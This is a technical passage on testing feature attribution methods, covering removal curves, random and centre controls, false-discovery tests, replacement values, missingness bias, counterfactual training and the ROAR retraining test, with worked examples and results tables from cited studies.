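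The scoring rule therefore has to match what the ranking claims. Samek and colleagues point out that gradient maps often discard the sign when they combine a pixel's colour channels into one number. A map of this kind can identify influential pixels but can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. (Signed rankings raise a further problem in tests that retrain the model.)

### Steps, stopping points and sums

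Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, because they cared about the order of the most relevant regions and not the rest. Stopping the four-feature test after two removals likewise ignores the order of the last two features, so the rankings a, b, c, d and a, b, d, c get identical scores.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes pixels from least to most relevant, at 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90%, and uses only images that the model classifies correctly. A larger area under the curve is better, because the remaining pixels should preserve the prediction.

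The score also depends on how it is calculated from the recorded values. The means in the four-feature table give every recorded value equal weight. The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines and measures the area below them, gives 0.29 for the right order and 0.71 for the reversed order, instead of 0.33 and 0.67. Hama and colleagues show that switching between the two calculations can't change which of two orders scores better on the same input, because every order starts and ends at the same values. Scores from two papers may still differ just because the papers used different calculations. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, because a result can be interpreted only in light of choices that papers often leave unstated.

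### When features interact

A random order gives an average area of 0.50 for the four-feature score, but not for every model. In the AND model from the previous section, removing the two inputs in either order gives 1, 0, 0, so the mean is always 0.33. In the OR model, either order gives 1, 1, 0 and a mean of 0.67. An area of 0.33 is the best possible result for the four-feature score, but any order produces it for AND.

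Hama and colleagues derived the average over all orders for any function. Let x be the original input and x′ the fully replaced one. For each set u of two or more features, let Δᵤ be the part of the change from removing u that the removal of smaller sets doesn't explain. The average height of the curve is

[f(x) + f(x′)]/2 + ½ Σᵤ [(1 − |u|)/(|u| + 1)] Δᵤ

In the AND model, removing either input alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so Δᵤ for the pair is +1. The formula gives 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. In the OR model, Δᵤ is −1, which gives 2/3.

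They also found that the area between the curve for a ranking and the curve for its reverse is zero on average for a random order, however the features interact. In the four-feature example, this area is 0.67 − 0.33, or about 0.33. For AND and OR it is 0, which is correct because neither order is better than the other. The area equals the difference between the insertion and deletion areas if both tests use the same replacement values.

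Interactions also mean that the ranking with the best theoretical justification may not have the best area. In one version of an example from Hama and colleagues, three features add 3, 2 and 1 to a score, but having the first two together subtracts 1.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5, with a mean of 2.75. Swapping the last two gives 0, 3, 4, 4.5, with a higher mean of 2.875. This can happen because the Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all orders, while the area measures it in only one. In models that add up separate contributions, sorting by Shapley value always gives the best area.

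The scores can also conflict. When a model only adds up feature contributions, comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score sum to the same total for every set of features, so the same set does best on both. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four interacting features and an original score of 20 for which this is not true. They compared three attributions on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, the average squared difference between the changes an attribution predicts and the actual changes.

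| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different attribution best. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first attribution assigns exactly these values, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 depend on the others, and keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. More measurements cannot settle which attribution is best, because each score tests a different claim.

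### Control rankings

The chance level varies with the model and the input, so a score means little without a control, which is usually a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random importance scores, averaged the results over 10 runs, and compared them with the results for rankings from LIME and from attention, the weights a network uses when combining words. The table shows three of their datasets, which cover film reviews, fact-checking (FEVER) and logical relations between sentences (e-SNLI).

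| Dataset | Score | LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency score | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| FEVER | Sufficiency score | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.437 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | Sufficiency score | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

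Lower sufficiency scores are better, but LIME's 0.389 on e-SNLI clearly beat chance, while attention's 0.122 on FEVER only matched it. On e-SNLI, attention kept less of the model's confidence than random tokens did.

Samek and colleagues also found a ranking that did worse than chance when they tested one scene classifier on two sets of photographs. Gradient maps beat random order at first on images from the classifier's own dataset, but fell below it on images from another. For every method they tried, the margin over chance was smaller for cluttered scenes than for photographs of single objects. They suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so even random removal destroys some of it.

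Repeating the test with the ranking reversed shows whether the order matters. If removing the lowest-ranked features first lowers the output as fast as removing the highest-ranked first, the ranking has not separated important features from unimportant ones.

Some controls follow a sensible pattern but ignore the model. Trędowicz and colleagues used one such control, called "Centre", alongside random order. People tend to film their subject in the middle of the frame, so a ranking that favours the centre may score well without any information about the network. An attribution method must beat such a ranking before its score is evidence that it found something specific to the model.

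Comparisons between models need a different control. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. One network, explained with a map built from its attention weights, had a deletion area of 0.211. The other three, explained with a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM, had areas from 0.432 to 0.525. Either the networks or the attribution methods could have caused the gap, so Jia and colleagues applied the same method to all four. They used RISE, from the paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, which estimates importance by masking images at random. All the areas fell to about 0.1, so most of the gap came from the attribution methods. This held when removed pixels were set to zero, but the order of the networks reversed when they were blurred instead.

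Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used random search as a harder control than a single random ranking. Random search tries many random sets of features and keeps the one that scores best. They tested popular attribution methods and their own search methods on six text datasets, giving every method the same computing budget. The only method that consistently beat random search was one of their own search methods. A method can therefore beat a single random ranking but score worse than the best of many random sets, although a set chosen for its score may have little other merit.

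### Testing for chance across cases

A ranking can beat a random one on a single input by luck. To test for this, a researcher can calculate the difference between the ranking's score and the random order's score on each input, then check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two on the same input controls for how well a random order scores on that input.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* follows this design. It uses 30 sales histories drawn at random from 174,685 and measures the absolute change in the forecast. The deletion curve therefore rises as the forecast moves away from the original, and the insertion curve falls as the forecast returns to it. The gaps below are positive when ranked order did better than random order.

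| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation across series | p-value | Mean gap over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 | 0.216 to 0.263 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.269 to 0.284 |

The p-value is the chance of an average gap at least this far from zero if the ranking were no better than random. Insertion has the larger gap but also the larger p-value, because its results varied more between series. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, ranked order did worse than random order on about a quarter of the series in the insertion test. The study supports the rankings on average but does not show that the explanation for any particular forecast is good.

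The five seeds changed only the random background data that SHAP uses to simulate missing values. The results agreed across seeds, so they did not depend on that sample, but they might not hold for a retrained forecaster. The use of SHAP also suggests that the test checked SHAP's ranking of single positions rather than the paper's main method, which reveals groups of positions in a fixed order and credits each group with the change in the forecast.

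Jia and colleagues retrained their networks using three seeds. They reported differences in deletion area of more than 1.1 standard deviations, along with bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result varies across repeated resamples of the test cases. Running 30 inputs with five seeds doesn't give 150 independent cases, because additional seeds show how results vary between training runs, not between inputs.

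### Testing sets of features for false discoveries

An average over many inputs does not show which features mattered for one prediction. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) treats each candidate set of features as a separate hypothesis. Its motivating example is an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation with a list of genes meant to explain it. If the list includes genes that the model ignored, the oncologist may look for a biological reason that doesn't exist.

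Burns and colleagues test whether the model's original output is unusually high compared with its outputs when uninformative values replace a feature. A standard test of whether the feature is related to the output would not help, because almost any change to a neural network's input changes the output slightly. With enough precision, every feature would count as important.

Their Interpretability Randomization Test draws K replacements for a set of features and runs the model on each altered input. Let t be the original result, such as the class probability, and t̃ₖ the result with the k-th replacement. The p-value is

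p = (1 + number of draws with t̃ₖ ≥ t) / (K + 1)

If none of 99 replacements gives a result as high as the original, p is 0.01. Testing many sets at this level would produce some false positives, so the method adjusts the threshold with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported sets that are not important. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

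Thousands of replacements for every set are too expensive when a large generative model has to produce them. The One-Shot Feature Test draws one replacement per set and calculates the difference z = t − t̃. For an unimportant set, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The test reports all sets with z at or above the lowest threshold z* for which

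(1 + number of sets with z ≤ −z*) / (number of sets with z ≥ z*) ≤ α

where α is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. With α = 0.1, the test must report at least ten sets or none, because the top of the fraction is never below 1. The proof requires the differences to be independent, which features of the same input rarely are. In simulations, however, both tests kept false discoveries under control and found most of the important features.

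In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected the one on the left and the One-Shot Feature Test selected the one on the right. The two selections look equally reasonable to a person. Replacing the right-hand impala with generated background sharply lowered the probability of the label "impala", while replacing the left-hand one hardly changed it.

The researcher has to choose the feature sets before seeing the results. Picking the features with the largest measured effects and then reporting those same measurements exaggerates their importance, because the selection favours features whose effects were inflated by chance. The p-values also depend on where the replacement values come from, so a set may be important with replacements from one source but not with those from another.

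## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

A model needs a value for every input, so a tester removes a feature by replacing its value with another. The choice of replacement can determine whether the feature appears to matter. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's income with a typical one lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.70. Replacing it with zero leaves the estimate at 0.80, because the model treats all incomes below $40,000 alike.

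*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines the important features of an input as the smallest set that is sufficient when values drawn from a distribution Q replace all the other features. A different Q can give a different set, so a claim that a feature is important is incomplete without a stated Q.

### The main options

| Replacement | In its favour | Against it |
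|---|---|---|
| Zero, or black | Simple and always the same | May be a meaningful value, such as no income or a night sky |
| Average over the data | Often plausible for a table column | May be a value that never occurs |
| Blurred copy of the image | Adds no sharp edges | Leaves colours and rough shapes |
| Nothing, with the text closed up around the gap | Needs no placeholder | Breaks the grammar and shifts every later word |
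| Mask token, a special placeholder for a hidden word | Keeps the other words in place | May not appear in the data for the model's task |
| Hiding the token from attention | Adds no content | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Random draw from the data (marginal replacement) | Each value is realistic by itself | The combination may be impossible |
| Generated value that fits the other features (conditional replacement) | The whole input looks realistic | May restore the removed evidence |

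Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement gives the better account of a model, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

Replacing a feature with an average can distort the results. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, tested handwritten digits whose pixels are essentially black or white. Replacing pixels with the average would have made the entire background look important, so they used the background value instead. For photographs, a common choice is to fill each segment with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared this with six fixed colours and with a random colour for each segment. It covered more and more of the image and measured how far the predicted probability moved. The segment's own average was the least effective at hiding the image.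 Using more segments made the problem worse, because a small segment is nearly uniform and its average looks much like the original.

### When black is evidence

Suppose a classifier scores photographs for the label "night" using the brightness of two regions, the sky (s) and a street lamp (l). Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score is 3(1 − s) + l. In one photograph the sky is black and the lamp is white, so the sky contributes 3 points and the lamp contributes 1, for a score of 4. The table shows the score after zero, one and two removals.

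| Replacement | Sky removed first | Mean | Lamp removed first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |
| Grey (0.5) | 4, 2.5, 2 | 2.83 | 4, 3.5, 2 | 3.17 |
| White (1) | 4, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 |

A lower mean is better. Ranking the sky first gives the lower mean when the replacement is grey or white, but the higher mean when it is black, because painting a black sky black changes nothing. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline would assign the sky zero importance, and a deletion test that uses black would give that ranking a better score. This agreement would not be independent evidence, because the method and the test both compare the photograph with the same black image.

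In a linear model, replacing a feature's value x with r lowers the model's score by w(x − r), where w is the feature's weight. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to prove that the replacement rule determines which attribution method scores best. When r is zero, the drop is wx, and the methods with the best deletion scores are integrated gradients, RISE, replacing one feature at a time, and multiplying the gradient by the input. If the rule adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is w/2 regardless of x, and the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

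They found the same instability in a trained network. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 photographs, using replacement rules that included noise, fixed values, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed greatly from rule to rule. Ranking by insertion score was steadier, but insertion starts from a fully replaced image, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. Methods may therefore have scored well by quickly making the image resemble the training data.

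Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes evidence without making the image unfamiliar to the network. They measured removal by the fall in the network's class scores, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among existing rules for choosing replacement values, those that removed more evidence also produced less familiar images. Most also failed to produce a neutral blank. When an image was made up entirely of replacement values, the network often predicted some class with confidence.

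They instead search for an image that makes every input to the network's final layer zero. This did better on the two measures together, but the measure of removal is biased towards it, because zero inputs leave only the final layer's fixed offsets in the class scores. Each network also needs its own blank image, so comparisons between networks would no longer use the same altered images.

### Five rules for text

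Language models have built-in ways to mark a missing word, which gives testers more options. Hase and colleagues compared five rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that they trained as classifiers. One task, SNLI, was to identify the logical relation between two sentences, and the other, SST-2, was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The rules were:

- Hide the token from attention, so that the rest of the network cannot draw on it.
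- Put the mask token in its place.
- Delete it and close up the text.
- Set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero.
- Have a language model fill the gap, and combine the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings.

Researchers compared replacement rules by training ten copies of each classifier with different random seeds and removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was. They wanted the rule that produced the least unfamiliar text because a model's response to strange inputs can depend on chance differences in training.

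Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask token were the two best rules. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with zero embeddings than with the mask token. Generated fillings were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Hase and colleagues recommend either of the two best rules for models with ordinary training.

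The poor result for generated text shows a weakness in using accuracy to measure how familiar an input is to the classifier. A language model can fill a gap in a negative review with "wonderful", which makes a fluent sentence but supports the wrong answer. Accuracy then falls because the text contains new evidence, even if the text resembles the classifier's training data. The experiment gives good reason to prefer the mask token to a zero embedding, since neither adds a word, but it can't show whether generated text is more or less familiar than either of them.

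### Missingness bias

Blanks can also push a model towards a particular answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces their example of a flatworm photograph with randomly scattered blanks. A classifier labelled it "crossword puzzle", which fits the pattern of blanks better than the worm.

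This complicates using a random ranking as a control. The textbook notes that scattered blanks can change a prediction more than orderly removal does, because their pattern adds information. A sound ranking may then seem no better than a random one. The bias also affects attribution methods that remove features to calculate their scores. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that the bias made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Jain and colleagues recommend vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can handle missing patches more naturally.

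*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, which suggests that hidden tumours don't fully explain it.

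They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal. Let p(c) be the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p′(c) the share of altered inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

Bias = Σ_c p′(c) log [p′(c) / p(c)]

If a model classifies 50% of the original scans and 90% of the altered scans as healthy, the bias is 0.37 using natural logarithms. A bias of zero means the overall shares match, but individual predictions may still have changed in opposite directions.

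Their remedy, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. If z is the list of class scores for an altered input, the corrected scores are Wz + b. MCal chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction on the unaltered input as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, meaning that any solution better than all its neighbours is also the best overall. Because the bias grows with the share of features removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

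MCal was tested on eight medical datasets. The table shows the bias on four of them, with lower values being better. The alternatives were using a different replacement rule, retraining the model on altered inputs, and letting the model accept missing features directly, through a built-in mechanism or an added one.

| Dataset | No remedy | Different replacement | Retraining | Accepting missing features | MCal |
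|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the eighth, the brain scans. Part of MCal's advantage came from using a separate correction for each removal level, because a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. MCal needs the model's class scores, which some commercial services don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

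It is less clear that MCal improves the explanations. On the brain scans, sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP fell after calibration, which suggests better rankings. But MCal trains the corrected model to keep its original answer when features are missing, so these scores should fall even if the rankings are no better. Comprehensiveness scores also fell. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but in a removal test it would suggest a worse ranking. The test also measures the corrected model, so its results apply to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

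*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* shows that models give unreliable probabilities for altered inputs and proves that this harms explanations. It proposes a related method, ReCalX, which recalibrates these probabilities and focuses on confidence rather than the balance between classes.

### Generated replacements

Generating a value that fits the other features avoids obvious blanks, but it can restore the information the tester meant to remove. Suppose the tester removes the missed payments from the loan application and draws a new number to suit the rest. The collections flag is still 1, and everyone in the bank's records with that flag has missed at least three payments. Every draw therefore leaves the estimate at 0.80, and the missed payments look irrelevant even though the model adds 0.50 for them. The tester would have to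 remove the flag as well to see that they matter. The smile detector described earlier had the same problem, because the generator used the dimples and eyes to redraw the mouth.

Popescu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Crude replacements produce false positives because the strange image itself changes the model's output, while generated ones produce false negatives because the new values are so similar to the old. They propose using knockoffs, which statisticians developed for selecting variables. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that can be swapped with the original without changing the overall distribution of the data. It adds no information about the outcome and is as weakly correlated with the original as possible.

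In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers replaced random pixels and looked for replacement rules that made the image less similar to the original while keeping the classifier's confidence high. Knockoffs from a small generative model balanced these goals best, while those from a larger model balanced them poorly because the model had overfitted. Many of the good knockoffs looked like a typical example of the same digit, so they could restore some of the evidence the test was meant to remove.

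A generator can also add evidence. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester removes the snow, the generator paints more snow to match what remains. If the tester removes the dog, the generator fills that space with snow too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky". Bhalla and colleagues add that large generators have their own biases and are also hard to interpret. They prefer to adapt the classifier until erasing irrelevant regions no longer changes its answer. In their example, a classifier that separates camels from cows should give the same answer when a plain colour covers the sky.

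### Regenerating surveillance video

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, checked whether a generator was creating the effects they wanted to measure. The detectors they studied score surveillance footage for events such as robberies, using numerical features that another network extracts from the video. For each video, one model predicted a graph linking agents to actions and actions to outcomes. The researchers then added noise to the video's features, and a generator reconstructed them using the graph as guidance.

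The targeted test removed every part of the graph that led to an outcome, and the control removed the same number of parts at random. The researchers measured how far each removal lowered the detector's AUC, the percentage chance that it scores an anomalous frame above a normal one. They measured each drop from the AUC on features reconstructed from the complete graph, which was within 0.30 points of the AUC on the original features.

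The next table shows how much AUC fell for three of the six detectors in the main experiment, with targeted removal before the slash and random removal after it. A negative number means AUC rose. Contrast training means training a component to respond strongly when the outcome parts are missing.

| Detector | Contrast training in the graph encoder only | Contrast training in the encoder and generator | No contrast training |
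|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.78 / −1.45 | 8.76 / 17.95 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| RTFM | 6.77 / 0.86 | −0.46 / 42.48 | 2.22 / 0.57 |
| DSANet | 4.23 / −1.22 | 42.81 / 13.53 | 1.65 / 1.00 |

They propose the first version. In it, targeted removal reduced all six detectors' performance more than random removal did, even though random removal typically changed the features at least as much. The size of the change therefore can't explain the result.

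When the generator also had contrast training, the targeted removal was clearly more damaging for only one detector and clearly less damaging for two. This generator made large changes whenever a graph differed from those it was trained on. A tester who saw only DSANet's 42.81-point fall might have taken it as strong evidence that the detector relied on outcomes.

The effect in the proposed version also depends on contrast training, since it disappeared when the researchers removed that training from the graph encoder. They argue that this training makes the removal targeted. But the training also used labels showing which videos contained an anomaly, and the AUC measures how well a detector makes nearly the same distinction. Some of the effect may therefore come from how the encoder represents outcomes, as well as from the detectors' reliance on them.

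The graph is uncertain too. When three vision-language models drew graphs of the same videos, they agreed fairly well on the parts but not on the links between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their links scored 0.14 to 0.25 for the same video, barely above the 0.11 to 0.17 for different videos of the same type of event. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret the fall in AUC as dependence on the content the graph encodes, not as proof that they removed a concept from the scene.

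## Separating lost evidence from an unfamiliar input

When removing features changes a model's output, the cause may be lost evidence or an unfamiliar input. Even a careful rule for replacing the features seldom produces an ordinary input, so several groups have tried to solve the problem by training models on altered inputs instead.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be. They used ResNet-50, a common image network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.

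| Network | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 76.68% |
| Original | 90% of pixels removed | 0.5% |
| Retrained on altered images | 90% of pixels removed | 63.53% |

When pixels were removed at random, the original network lost 76 points of accuracy. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, lost only 13. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. Since random removal can lower the original network's accuracy this much, a steep fall after removing the highest-ranked pixels is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

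### One model, one response

Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, there are no separate effects of lost evidence and unfamiliar input to distinguish. The tester replaced some features and the output changed, so the replacement caused the change. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

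Hase and colleagues also object that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey different information from what people expect. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence, which should depend on the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the model's response also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and settings that the designer chose for other purposes.

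Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token. Since each input is only one word, every altered input is the same lone mask token, which never appeared in training. The dictionary therefore gives no basis for the model's output on this input, and the output can change with the random seed. Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the word's importance is 0.05. If another seed leads to 0.20 for the mask token, the importance is 0.75.

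How much this matters depends on why someone runs the test. A bank that expects some applications to arrive with a blank field needs to know how its model will respond to them, including any quirks due to the random seed. If the bank instead wants to know what the model learned from past borrowers, those quirks are noise.

### Training with random removals

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training as a remedy. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. A well-trained model should then learn to give a less certain answer when the decisive words are missing, based on the words that remain, which is the response a removal test needs.

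Ideally, training would remove features according to the same rankings that the tester later checks. But computing those rankings can take up to 1,000 extra runs of the model per input, and the rankings change as the model learns. In a limited trial, models trained with ranked removals sometimes seemed less robust than models trained with random removals.

The remedy lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six text datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, and accuracy on one dataset rose slightly. But the remedy improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also removed most of the differences between replacement rules, although hiding tokens from attention and setting their embeddings to zero still differed by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing.

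The training also changed the scores of attribution methods. The table gives results for SNLI, in percentage points. The Anchors method searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, and random search is the control described earlier.

| Method | Sufficiency score, ordinary training | Sufficiency score, random removals | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, random removals |
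|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, when the models were trained normally. The ranking reversed when training included random removals, so it depended on how the models responded to unfamiliar text. Random search did much worse after training with removals. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar altered text makes it easier to find a few words that push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring ordinary models because those models seem easier to explain.

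Counterfactual Training can't fix a test of a model that is already in use, because the developer has to apply it during training. It also doesn't guarantee that the seed will stop affecting the results. However, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes masked fine-tuning, a similar method for RoBERTa that did not lower performance on any of 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer off-distribution for the resulting models.

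### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues instead train new models for the test itself. Their retraining test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
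4. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat the training five times, average the results, and compare them with those for control rankings.

Lower accuracy suggests that the ranking found the useful pixels. A companion test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so in that test higher accuracy suggests a better ranking. The controls were a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

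They first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the answer:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with y = 1 when z > 0

Here z is the signal, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each. The coefficients a and d are the same for every example, and only the first four values of a are nonzero. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 unrelated features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it did not fall until all 12 unrelated features (75% of the total) were gone and the test began to remove the four related ones.

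They then tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. The table shows some of the ImageNet accuracies. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image before averaging them.

| Ranking | ROAR, top 90% removed (lower is better) | KAR, top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
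| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09% | 63.25% |

On ROAR, three popular methods and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random order. Squared SmoothGrad did far better, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. Hooker and colleagues concluded that many popular methods are no better than guessing. But KAR gives nearly the opposite order, with the three popular methods ahead of random and squared SmoothGrad slightly behind it. Hooker and colleagues put less weight on KAR because most methods scored within a narrow range on it. Later researchers, however, have found several reasons to doubt the ROAR results.

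### A retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they score a different network from the one that produced the rankings. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably useful to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the original network may have ignored those pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information.

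Their artificial data show how far the two models can diverge. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, so a model has to cancel it to find the answer, and the 12 unrelated features help it do so. In a simpler version with two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η, where η is the noise and the answer is the sign of z. By itself x₂ carries no information about the answer, but subtracting it from x₁ leaves z/10, so a model that uses both features this way is always right. If the tester sets x₂ to zero, the model is left with z/10 + η, which has the same sign as z only 53% of the time when z and η are standard normal.

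The early fall in accuracy without retraining was therefore partly a correct finding about the fitted model. ROAR's result was also correct, but it measured whether the data still contained the answer. After the 12 features were removed, a new model could cancel the noise by comparing the four related features with one another.

The bank's count model from the first section has the same problem. If the bank deleted missed payments from its records and retrained, the new model could use the collections flag, which switches on at exactly the same point. Accuracy would not change, so ROAR would rate missed payments as unimportant, although the original model relied on them and ignored the flag. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. Such a drop would show that the two columns matter together, but not which one the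 bank's model used.

They also warn against using ROAR with algorithms that select a few features and ignore the rest, such as a single decision rule, unless the tester ranks the features again after each retraining. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR can't be used to check the explanation of a single prediction, because it produces one accuracy for a whole dataset.

### The shape of the removed region

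Retraining also lets a network learn from the gaps left by removed pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels first, so the test blanks them out. A retrained network can then get every answer right from the position of the blank patch. Because accuracy stays high, ROAR gives the good ranking a bad score.

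They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels (the mask), and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of that information the altered image conceals. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit. If the blank patch is visible, the altered image conceals nothing, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the replacement hides the patch completely, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

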